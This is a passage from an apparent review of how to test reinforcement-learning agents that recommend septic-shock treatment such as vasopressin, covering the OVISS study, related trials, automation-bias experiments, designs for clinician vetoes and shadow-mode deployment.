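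The decision to test should be one that staff can reverse if it proves to be a mistake. Zhao argues that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the more evidence it should require. Starting vasopressin is only partly reversible. Staff can stop the infusion, and its effect on blood pressure soon fades, but they cannot always undo the harm if the drug has cut off the blood supply to the fingers or the gut. In *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, a study of 155 patients by de Nadal (2026), 7.7% had such damage to the fingers or toes, though not all of them had received vasopressin.

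The decision should have some effect that appears quickly, so that staff can notice trouble and respond. Blood pressure, for example, responds to vasopressin within minutes. But as the AI Clinician's developers pointed out, a treatment can improve blood pressure and still worsen survival, so a team cannot use blood pressure to show that patients benefit.

The clinician needs enough time to check each recommendation before it takes effect. An hourly decision about vasopressin allows this, but the brain stimulator that changed its output every two seconds was too fast. The team should also confirm that a suitable clinician is available at night, since patients can go into shock at any hour.

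Another advantage of vasopressin is that doctors often give it at a fixed dose. The trial by Peltan and colleagues, for example, uses 0.03 units per minute in both groups. The choice of whether to start it is therefore close to the decision doctors actually make. For norepinephrine, the same choice would leave out most of the decisions, because staff keep adjusting the dose.

Loop diuretics, drugs such as furosemide that make the kidneys excrete more salt and water, fall somewhere in between. They act within hours, and doctors can easily withhold the next dose. But patients need widely different doses, and a dose that is too small has almost no effect. A trial of an agent that only recommended giving or withholding the drug could fail because clinicians chose the wrong doses. To prevent this, the team would have to write a dosing protocol or let the agent recommend the dose, in which case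 the action would no longer be binary.

### The OVISS agent

The OVISS agent learned from 3,608 patients in five Californian hospitals, all of whom were already receiving norepinephrine. Kalimouttou and colleagues split each stay into one-hour steps, for up to 120 hours. At each step, the agent recommended whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, an organ failure score, and lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood during shock.

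They then compared the agent's recommendations with what clinicians had done for 10,217 patients in 227 other hospitals:

| | Clinicians | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 µg/kg/min | 0.20 µg/kg/min |
| Median organ-failure score at the start (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |

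Kalimouttou and colleagues describe the agent as recommending vasopressin earlier and more often. The difference in frequency is much larger than the difference in timing. The medians also describe different groups of patients, because the agent would have given vasopressin to at least 5,698 patients, more than half of the total, who never received it from clinicians. The treatment these patients received could not match the agent's recommendations throughout. Among 2,362 patients for whom the agent recommended vasopressin and clinicians gave it, only 14% started it in the hour that the agent first recommended. A binary action does not guarantee many matching patients if the agent's recommendations differ widely from current practice.

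#### The estimated effect

Kalimouttou and colleagues used importance weighting to estimate that the agent's reward exceeded the clinicians' by 31 points (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). The reward combines survival with laboratory readings, so these points do not convert into lives saved. In the 628 Californian patients set aside for testing, the interval was −48 to 129, which is too wide to be useful.

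They also compared hours when clinicians' actions matched the agent's choices with hours when they did not, weighting the patients to balance their recorded differences. Agreement was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91) and 53% lower odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support (odds ratio 0.47), but no difference in the need for a ventilator.

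The odds ratio measures agreement between clinicians and the agent, including when both held vasopressin back, not the effect of early treatment. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* therefore overstates the main result when it attributes the 19% reduction to starting the drug earlier than in usual care. In the same article, the intensive-care doctor Natalie Achamallah makes the sounder point that OVISS does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

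The estimate is also fragile. When Kalimouttou and colleagues changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). The association also lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps and when they weighted every part of the reward equally. Zhao argues that researchers should treat sensitivity to the reward as a primary analysis, because if a small change in the reward changes the policy a lot, they have not yet specified the problem properly.

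The choice of reward may partly explain why the agent recommended vasopressin to nearly everyone. Adding vasopressin lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, and the agent earned reward for lower norepinephrine doses. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* notes that two large randomised trials, VASST and VANISH, confirmed this sparing effect but did not find a reduction in overall mortality. Gottesman and colleagues' ventilation agent overused its only treatment until they gave it others. The OVISS agent also had only one treatment to recommend and may have the same fault, though nobody seems to have tested this.

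Unrecorded reasons for treatment remain a concern despite the weighting. The records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control. To estimate how much such gaps might matter, Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value of 1.46. An unrecorded factor could therefore explain away the association if it were linked to both agreement with the agent and death by risk ratios of at least 1.46 each, beyond the factors they had adjusted for. By the same formula, a factor with risk ratios of about 1.27 could make the result statistically non-significant. Associations this strong would not be unusual in intensive care. The researchers suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer attention from staff, which could itself improve survival.

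The study by de Nadal gives another reason for caution. At one hospital, the protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min and not before. Mortality was 30.6% among patients whose treatment followed the protocol and 52.6% among the rest, and an association remained after adjustment for severity. Agreement with the OVISS agent was also associated with better survival, but more than half of the agent's recommended starts came at norepinephrine doses below 0.25, which this hospital would have considered premature. The patients differed between the two studies, so both rules could be right where they were tested. It seems more likely that at least part of each association arises because patients who are easier to treat according to a rule are also more likely to survive.

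### The trial of earlier vasopressin

Peltan and colleagues designed the VASSPR trial, which tested earlier vasopressin directly. It did not test the OVISS agent, and enrolment began in February 2024, more than a year before the OVISS paper appeared. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated each month between the lower and the higher threshold, in random order. Standard electronic orders specified when nurses should start the drug, but doctors could use another threshold or not give vasopressin.

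The trial's results came out in October 2026. According to HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026), it included 3,959 patients, and 31.8% of those under the lower threshold died within 28 days, compared with 33.0% under the higher one. The two strategies led to different treatment. Among patients whom the choice of threshold was likely to affect, 68.0% received vasopressin under the lower threshold and 42.7% under the higher. The median doses of other vasopressors before vasopressin was started were 0.14 and 0.34 µg/kg/min, respectively.

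Peltan, quoted in Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia*, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient's shock worsens. That is a reasonable reading of the average result, but the trial does not rule out a modest benefit from starting earlier. If the two groups were about equal in size, a simple calculation that ignores grouping by hospital gives a 95% interval from about 4 fewer deaths to 2 more per 100 patients. Many patients also received the same treatment they would have received under the other threshold, which would dilute any effect.

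This is discouraging for the OVISS agent, but not decisive. The gap in norepinephrine dose between the agent's recommended starts and clinicians' actual starts was about the same as the gap between the two groups in VASSPR, so starting vasopressin earlier in general is unlikely to reduce deaths by much. The agent could still be useful if it picks the right moment for each patient, which a single threshold cannot do. But it recommends the drug for 87% of patients, so it can do little to select who should get it.

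Another trial, the CASPER pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, is closer to what a test of an agent would require. According to MedPath's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, it aims to build software, within the hospital's electronic records, that randomly assigns patients to early or standard vasopressin. The pilot plans to enrol 300 patients, mainly to test whether the software can produce two groups that start the drug at different norepinephrine doses. CASPER does not test a learned agent either, but a trial of one could use similar software. The OVISS researchers intend to introduce their model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

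### What a binary action leaves out

The OVISS agent recommends when to start vasopressin, but not how much to give or how to withdraw it. Patients in a trial could therefore do badly because the drug was withdrawn wrongly, even if the agent chose the right time to start it. If they did well, the result would apply only to the dosing and withdrawal that the trial's clinicians used. A team can make the result easier to interpret by specifying the dosing and withdrawal in the protocol.

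A clinician also needs to check recommendations not to start the drug, since untreated low blood pressure is one of the hazards that Festor and colleagues counted. The obvious design, an alert that appears only when the agent recommends starting the drug, leaves recommendations to wait unchecked. But a clinician shown every hourly recommendation, up to 120 of them, would soon stop reading. A workable compromise is to have a clinician confirm the decision to wait at set times, with a hand-written rule that calls them sooner if blood pressure stays below a fixed level.

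Small risks also add up when the agent answers a yes-or-no question every hour. Suppose that 0.5% of recommendations to wait are dangerous and that these errors occur independently. Over 24 hourly recommendations to wait, about 11% of patients would receive at least one dangerous recommendation. The team should therefore report dangerous recommendations per patient as well as per recommendation. Adding steps also makes it less likely that the agent and clinician agree throughout a course of treatment. With 85% agreement at each step, and under the same assumption of independence, they would agree at every step in only about 2% of 24-step courses.

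The interval between decisions is part of the action. An agent trained on hourly decisions learns that "not yet" means waiting an hour, but if clinicians review its recommendations only every four hours at night, "not yet" means waiting four. Frost and colleagues saw a related problem in their diabetes simulator. Agents trained on records cut into ten-minute steps learned to rely on frequent chances to adjust the insulin. When decisions came less often, an action could continue for much longer than it had in training, and only one of the three algorithms did better than the simulated clinician, by a modest margin. More frequent decisions did not solve the problem. Frost and colleagues suspect that treating a two-hour infusion as twelve separate decisions gives an agent more opportunities to make errors that compound.

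A good result for one action does not validate an agent's recommendations for others. If the AI Clinician proved good at deciding when to start a vasopressor, its fluid recommendations would still be untested. A team also can't simply hide the fluid recommendations and test the rest, because the AI Clinician learned to recommend vasopressors on the assumption that patients would also receive its recommended fluids. If clinicians choose the fluids, a different vasopressor policy may be better, so the team should retrain the agent for the narrower task and repeat the checks on past records.

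### Capped changes and sets of acceptable options

Some treatments, such as insulin, make sense only as a choice of dose. One option for these is a capped dose change, in which the agent may raise or lower the current dose by no more than a fixed amount. The clinician then judges a small change to a dose the patient is already receiving. This limits the harm from a single mistaken approval, if the current dose was reasonable.

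Small steps can add up to a large change. With a cap of 20% an hour, six maximum increases in a row would take norepinephrine from 0.20 to about 0.60 µg/kg/min, though no single step would look alarming. The team therefore needs a second limit on the total change since a clinician last set the dose independently. A cap can also be dangerous when a patient suddenly gets worse and needs a much larger dose at once. Clinicians have to be free to exceed the cap, and the display should show when a recommendation is the largest change the agent is permitted to recommend, because the patient may need more.

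Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, proposed another approach, in which the agent offers a set of options that it estimates to be nearly equivalent and the clinician picks one. A simple way to define such a set is:

acceptable options in state s = every action a for which Q(s, a) ≥ Q_best(s) − m

Q(s, a) is the estimated total reward after taking action a in state s, Q_best(s) is the highest estimate among the available actions, and m is how far below Q_best(s) the designers will let an option fall. Suppose four doses have estimated values of 80, 79, 78.5 and 70. With a margin of 2, the agent would offer the first three. The clinician could then choose between them using information the agent doesn't have, such as a side effect the patient had last year.

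Recommending a set of acceptable options suits medicine well, because the records often cannot distinguish between similar doses and a single recommendation would wrongly imply that they can. As Gottesman and colleagues noted, it also yields more past patients whose treatment matches a recommendation. But each option's value is estimated from past records and inherits their faults. A dangerous option can enter the set because its value was overestimated, and the clinician may trust it more because it appears in a list of acceptable choices. The clinician therefore has to check every option, or at least the one chosen, before it can affect the patient.

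The margin applies at every step, so small losses can also add up here. Ten choices, each 2 points below the best, could together lose up to 20 points if the designers calculate the agent's values as though clinicians will choose the best option at every later step. The designers can guard against this by assuming instead that clinicians will always pick the worst option in the set.

A set also makes the adoption rate harder to interpret. An agent that offered 24 of the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor would have an adoption rate close to 100% without giving useful advice. The team should report the size of the sets alongside the adoption rate, and log both the option the clinician chose and the one they would have chosen without the agent.

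## Experiments on whether clinicians catch dangerous recommendations

Whichever decision a team tests, its patients rely on a clinician to recognise and refuse dangerous recommendations. Researchers can safely measure how often clinicians do this by deliberately giving them some dangerous advice while they treat simulated patients.

The main concern is automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that a system fails to flag. An agent that wrongly recommends waiting makes both errors more likely, because the clinician gets bad advice and no prompt to act.

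### The Imperial College simulation

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that most closely resembles having a clinician check a treatment agent's recommendations. The team at Imperial College London, which included three of the AI Clinician's developers, recruited 38 intensive-care physicians. Each physician reviewed six simulated patients with sepsis in a room with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a screen showing the AI's advice. A researcher played the bedside nurse.

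For each patient, the physician first prescribed a dose of fluid and a dose of norepinephrine for the next hour, and could ask for a senior colleague's opinion. The screen then showed the AI's recommended doses. The physician rated how much they agreed with them, prescribed again, and could again ask for help. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They asked this separately because a physician can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous.

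The researchers had written all the recommendations. Each physician saw four safe and two unsafe recommendations, which made 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, as in the hazard scenarios the group had earlier counted in past records. One example was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose heart valves were infected and leaking. The researchers told the physicians that the AI had done well on past records but that nobody had tested it prospectively.

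Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21% to 37%). The 92% rejection rate for unsafe recommendations in the paper's abstract also counts cases where the physician would have let the recommendation through but asked for a senior opinion.

Festor and colleagues assume that a senior colleague would most likely have refused these recommendations, but nobody played that role in the experiment. Based on the percentages, physicians failed to stop 13 unsafe recommendations and asked for help with about 7 of them, which is close to the rate at which they asked for help after unsafe recommendations in general (57%). They had already wanted help in 40% of trials before seeing any advice. They probably made some of the requests because the patient was difficult, not because they suspected the AI, so 83% is the safer figure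 to plan with.

Physicians with less than five years in intensive care stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations, and more experienced physicians stopped 83%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The junior physicians asked for a second opinion more often (70% against 28%). Juniors either stopped or asked for a second opinion on 94% of the unsafe recommendations, and seniors did so on 91%.

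In one of each physician's two unsafe trials, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind. Of the 38 physicians, 36 kept their original decision. The other two, both junior, had stopped the unsafe recommendation but then agreed to let it through.

#### Doses that drift towards bad advice

Physicians changed their prescription in 46% of trials after seeing the advice. The researchers measured the pull of each recommendation with a simple ratio:

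influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

If a physician first prescribes 0.20 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, sees a recommendation of 0.80 and changes the dose to 0.26, the dose has moved a tenth of the way to the recommendation, so the influence is 0.1. This ratio did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. But extreme recommendations are further from the first dose, so the same ratio means a bigger change. Vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe recommendations and 0.01 after safe ones. A physician can therefore reject a dangerous dose and still give more than they had intended, and a trial that records only the rejection would miss this.

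#### Attention to explanations

The screen also showed four explanations of each recommendation, such as the patient readings that had contributed most to it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed where 19 of the physicians looked. The physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times on average, against 704), but almost all of the extra looks went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew 94 looks in unsafe trials and 75 in safe ones, which was not a significant difference. The physicians also did not look back at the chart or monitor significantly more often to work out what was wrong.

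This is weak evidence against explanations. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect a difference of that size. They also showed the same explanations with the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so physicians could hardly have used them to find the error. Other kinds of explanation may do better. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, an experiment with chest X-rays, supports explanations that readers can check against the image. A treatment agent could similarly list the readings it used and when staff took them, so that a clinician could notice, for example, that a blood pressure reading was an hour old.

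### Why a real ward may be harder

The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and Festor and colleagues warn that this could inflate the stopping rate. In a trial, the blocking rules described earlier would withhold extreme overdoses before a clinician sees them, leaving the clinician to catch the less obvious dangers that the rules miss. The simulation did not measure how well physicians catch those.

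The physicians also had plenty of time, averaging 5.4 minutes per patient among those with eye-tracking data. They had no other patients, and nobody interrupted them. A third of the advice was unsafe, so they had good reason to stay alert, whereas a clinician on a ward might approve dozens of sound recommendations before a dangerous one appears. They knew that researchers were watching and had heard that the AI was unproven. All of them had committed to their own dose before seeing the advice, which not every hospital system would require.

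The errors in the invented advice were also easier to catch because the researchers left the chart correct. A real agent may err because the chart is wrong, for instance after a faulty blood-pressure reading, and a clinician who relies on the same chart may make the same mistake. Each physician saw each patient only once, so the experiment could not test whether physicians would catch a series of small dose increases that are each reasonable but dangerous in total.

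On balance, the catch rate on a ward is more likely to be below 83% than above it, although some features of the simulation may have made the task harder than real work. Physicians get fewer clues from a mannequin than from a patient, and intensive-care physicians in Britain usually set a blood pressure target and let the nurse adjust the dose. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because it treats two decisions by the same physician as independent.

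### A thousand recommendations

Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them dangerous, and that clinicians respond as they did in the simulation.

| | Vetoed | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Safe | 284 | 696 | 980 |
| Total | 301 | 699 | 1,000 |

About 3 dangerous recommendations get through. Clinicians also veto 284 safe ones, so only about 1 veto in 18 stops a dangerous recommendation. This ratio would be lower with a safer agent, about 1 in 175 if only 2 recommendations in 1,000 were dangerous. It depends mostly on how often clinicians veto safe recommendations. If they did so 5% of the time instead of 29%, the ratio would be 1 in 4.

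A clinician whose vetoes are mostly unnecessary may come to see the check as a formality and start approving recommendations without reading them. Or the clinician may never discover that the vetoes were unnecessary, because the patient receives a different treatment and nobody learns what the vetoed one would have done. The simulation was too short to show which is more likely.

Unnecessary vetoes also change the treatment that the trial is testing. Suppose the agent differs from what clinicians would have done in 400 of the 1,000 cases, and all 301 vetoes fall among those. Patients then receive the agent's choice in only 99 of those 400 cases. The adoption rate would be 70%, but treatment would match usual care in 901 of the 1,000 cases. If the trial found no benefit, nobody could tell whether the agent's choices were no better than usual care or the vetoes had removed most of their benefit.

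Some of the 284 vetoes may be justified. "Safe" in the simulation meant that a dose was not extreme, and a physician might still have had good reason to prefer another. The physicians also disagreed widely with each other. Before they saw any advice, the fluid rates they prescribed differed from the group's average for the same patient by a mean of 217 mL an hour, according to Nagendran and colleagues. A recommendation that one physician considers ordinary will therefore look wrong to another.

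### Experiments with other tasks and other errors

The Imperial group had earlier tested real recommendations from the AI Clinician. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for patients described on a computer. Doctors saw the patient's data alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a simple explanation. For the same patient, fluid prescriptions from doctors shown the AI's doses differed by an average of 90 mL an hour from those of doctors without advice. The difference was about the same when the explanation was added (85 mL). Showing other doctors' doses led to a difference of 70 mL, but this was not statistically significant.

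The experiment shows that a clinician who has seen the agent's advice no longer judges it independently. It cannot show whether the advice improved or worsened prescribing, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients. The doctors' experience and attitude to AI did little to predict how closely they followed the advice, so a trial team can't protect patients simply by choosing senior or sceptical checkers.

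Diagnosis has right answers, so experiments on diagnosis can measure the harm done by wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20).

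When physicians read bad advice, the harm was probably greater than 14 points. Half of the advice in the group with errors was sound, and only about 70% of physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether training helped, only that 20 hours was not enough to prevent the harm.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The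 physicians in the simulation did much better, probably because an extreme dose is easier to recognise than a plausible but wrong reading of an image.

Clinicians do not always reject a recommendation they suspect is wrong. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 written cases each, and about half of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted 50% of them. They rejected 16.5% of the correct ones. The figures do not transfer directly to a trial, because participants judged whether recommendations were correct, not whether they were dangerous, and most were nurses. But at these rates, 10 dangerous recommendations would get through in the 1,000-recommendation example instead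 of 3, while the share of vetoes that stopped a real danger would be 1 in 17, almost the same as before. A team therefore cannot tell from that share how many dangerous recommendations its clinicians are missing.

An experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) came close to testing whether clinicians notice over time that an agent's advice leads to bad results. In it, 105 physicians decided whether to give a fictitious drug to each of 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as highly or poorly sensitive to it. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever the label.

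Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others, and at the end they still believed it worked better in the first group. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. The physicians rated its effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47 for the rest.

Vinas and colleagues note that following the label may have been sensible, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease. A real clinician would know the patient's history and the drug, but would also see fewer comparable patients, more slowly, with outcomes that depend on many other things. If physicians failed to learn from 60 clear outcomes in one sitting, a trial team should not expect clinicians to detect a faulty policy from bedside experience.

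### Judging advice that is meant to differ from usual care

In all these diagnostic experiments, the researchers knew which advice was wrong. But a learned treatment agent is worth testing only if it sometimes recommends something clinicians would not have done, and nobody knows beforehand whether those recommendations are better. The clinician has to judge them using knowledge of usual care, which the agent is supposed to improve on. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which a system could give better results on average but occasionally recommend something harmful, without any explanation that would help the user tell harmful recommendations from good ones.

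Clinicians may accept advice only when they already agree with it. Micocci, Kettley-linsell and colleagues, in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, interviewed nine intensive-care clinicians and nurses in three London hospitals. The participants preferred suggestions that matched their own views and did not endanger the patient, and they often wanted a colleague's confirmation when unsure. This is cautious, but clinicians who checked recommendations this way would veto those that differed from their own judgement, which are the ones the trial needs to test.

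A narrower definition of danger helps. The clinician should have to name a specific harm the recommendation is likely to cause this patient, such as fluid in the lungs, and not just call the dose unusual. This works best when both options are already within usual practice, as with the timing of vasopressin, because a recommendation that is surprising for this patient will still have been tried on others. It works less well for an agent that recommends doses doctors rarely give, because nobody has enough experience to know what harm to expect.

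Even a specific prediction of harm can be wrong. Independent experts who don't know the patient's outcome can review each veto afterwards and judge whether it was reasonable. They cannot judge whether it helped the patient, because nobody saw what the vetoed treatment would have done. The experts will also disagree. When the Imperial group piloted its scenarios on other doctors, only 93% of their ratings agreed on which recommendations were safe, even though the scenarios were extreme cases chosen to be clear.

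### Designing the check

Nobody appears to have compared a complete clinician check with a simpler one in a randomised experiment. Researchers have tested a few of the features below separately, usually on diagnosis. The other features are based on reasoning about the errors described above.

#### Recording the clinician's own plan first

The clinician should record a plan before the agent's recommendation appears. The plan shows what the patient would otherwise have received, so the team can separate recommendations that changed treatment from those that matched the plan. Recording the plan first may also reduce automation bias, but the evidence is thin. The Imperial simulation used this order for everyone, so it had no comparison group.

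*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing physicians an AI's answer before or after they gave their own, in 70 physicians diagnosing written cases. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, seeing the AI's answer first was better by 8.9 points. That counts against having clinicians record their own plan first, but only when the AI is good. This AI scored about as well alone as the physicians did with it, and the researchers planted no errors, so being influenced by it usually helped. The trial did not test whether either order works as a safety check when the AI's advice is bad.

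The same trial gives a reason to hide the clinician's plan from the agent, which may otherwise simply agree with it. When physicians entered their answers first, the AI's own list of diagnoses included all of theirs in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

#### Separating danger from disagreement

After seeing the recommendation, the clinician should answer two questions: "Is this dangerous for this patient?" and "Would you do something different?" Clinicians who judge the recommendation dangerous veto it. If they would only do something different, they log the disagreement, and the protocol can call for them to carry out the recommendation anyway if both options are within usual practice. They must remain free to refuse, but the trial should count such a refusal separately from a veto for danger.

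The Imperial researchers asked physicians separately whether they agreed with a recommendation and whether to stop it. Physicians still stopped 29% of safe recommendations, so separate questions are not enough to prevent unnecessary vetoes. Requiring physicians to name a harm before stopping a recommendation seems the most promising change, but nobody has tested whether it would reduce these vetoes.

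#### Requiring a reason

A clinician who vetoes a recommendation should choose a reason from the agreed list of hazards or write a new one. The team can then see which dangers recur and which vetoes reflect a preference. But if only vetoes require a reason, approving is easier, and a tired clinician will approve more. Approving should therefore take similar effort. For example, the clinician could be asked to confirm the patient's current blood pressure. This argument is untested, and the confirmation may become automatic after a few hundred repetitions.

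#### A route to a senior colleague

Clinicians who are unsure about a recommendation, especially juniors, should be able to refer it to a named senior who is available at any hour. The simulation shows that juniors would often refer recommendations, but not that seniors would catch the dangerous ones. Seniors in the simulation stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations themselves, so an unsafe recommendation that is referred should count as stopped only once the senior has refused it. The senior should see the patient's data before hearing the junior's opinion.

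In the meantime, the recommendation should stay on hold and the patient should receive ordinary care. A nurse should be free to raise a concern about any approval. But only the senior should be able to reverse a veto made on safety grounds, because the scripted nurse persuaded two juniors to let unsafe advice through.

#### A time limit with a safe default

Each recommendation needs an expiry time, because the patient's condition may change before the clinician answers and make the recommendation dangerous. If the clinician has not answered by then, the software should never treat silence as approval. Automatically rejecting the recommendation can also be unsafe, because the patient may urgently need the recommended treatment. The best default is to follow the plan that the clinician recorded beforehand and call a second clinician. If there is no recorded plan, staff should continue the current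 treatment while they wait for the second clinician, unless blood pressure or another measurement crosses a fixed limit that calls for emergency care.

Nobody has tested this default, and the effect of the time limit is also uncertain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathologists' work, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but appeared to make it more severe, though the researchers caution that they had too few cases to be sure about frequency. The limit should therefore be long enough for the clinician to examine the patient. Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing answers as rejections, which is reasonable in a pilot study. In a trial, this would make absent clinicians appear vigilant, so the team should log expired recommendations separately from rejections.

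#### Showing when the agent is unsure

A signal that a recommendation may be wrong is one of the few features supported by randomised evidence. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the system's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating based on the judgement of three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

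The traffic light reminded physicians to be careful and also gave them some information about which advice was wrong. A treatment agent would need an equally informative signal, which may be hard to build. A team could train several versions of the agent and show a warning when they disagree, but the repeated versions of Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis agent mostly disagreed with the original. A warning that appears on most recommendations would soon lose its effect. Versions trained on the same records can also agree on a mistake, and a green light would then make the clinician's check worse.

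The agent could instead give no recommendation when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an experiment with clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more of the cases they should have detected (false negatives). In a treatment trial, a clinician might similarly take a missing recommendation to mean that the patient needs nothing. The screen should state that the agent has no recommendation and that the clinician must decide.

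#### Training and testing the checkers

Before the trial, each clinician should work through simulated cases, some with known hazards. The hazards should include failures to treat, borderline doses and errors in the chart, because testing only extreme overdoses would overstate how well clinicians catch dangerous recommendations. Most cases should be safe, so that the team can also measure unnecessary vetoes. Clinicians should learn the correct answer after each case, since the physicians in the fictitious-drug experiments did not work out the answers from outcomes. Such feedback may not be enough, as Choudhury and colleagues' participants received it throughout and still accepted half of the wrong advice.

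The order of the cases may also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later. Dratsch and colleagues started with a long run of correct advice, which suits a study of automation bias but would prepare a checker poorly. A checker should see a dangerous recommendation early, though none of these experiments compared different starting sequences.

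A short test is a poor measure of an individual clinician. One who catches only 60% of dangerous recommendations would still catch at least eight out of ten in about one test in six. The team should use the results to estimate the group's catch rate and to find hazards that many clinicians miss. If the group often misses a particular hazard, more training may not be enough, and a blocking rule or a narrower choice of decisions would protect patients better. The test also takes place before the trial, when clinicians are rested and expect errors, so the team will have to keep monitoring how well they catch dangerous recommendations once patients are involved.

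## Silent running and first use at the bedside

In the Imperial simulation, researchers wrote both the advice and the charts. In a working hospital, the agent has to make its own recommendations from whatever the record contains then, even if laboratory results are late or fields are blank. A team can test how well it does this by running it in shadow mode, on live patient data but with its output hidden from the treating clinicians. If it performs well, the team can start showing its recommendations to doctors who can act on them.

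### How shadow mode works

Suppose a patient is in septic shock at two in the afternoon. The software reads the latest measurements from the hospital's electronic record, as it would in real use, and the agent recommends 0.20 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. The software stores this recommendation in a log that nobody can edit, along with the time, the agent's version and every measurement it used. The timestamp ensures that the agent used only measurements available at two o'clock, which the AI Clinician's makers could not guarantee with old records. The patient's doctors see none of this and prescribe 0.12 µg/kg/min.

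A clinician who is not treating the patient then reviews the case. The reviewer sees the record as it stood at two o'clock and writes down a dose before seeing the agent's. The reviewer then judges whether the agent's dose meets the trial's definition of a dangerous recommendation. Ideally, the reviewer also judges the treating doctor's dose, with the two doses unlabelled and in random order, so that an opinion about AI cannot bias the judgment. The reviewer should not know what happened to the patient later. Finally, the team compares the agent's doses hour by hour with those the patient received.

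A reviewer who works while the patient is still in intensive care may notice a danger that the treating team has missed. The protocol should let the reviewer phone the ward. It should also require a log of the call, because the study has then influenced that patient's treatment.

### What a silent run can measure

A model that did well on old records can fail on live data. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model for predicting obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a blockage, in infants. In shadow mode, its AUC (the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen infant with the condition above one without it) fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than guessing. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent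 datasets.

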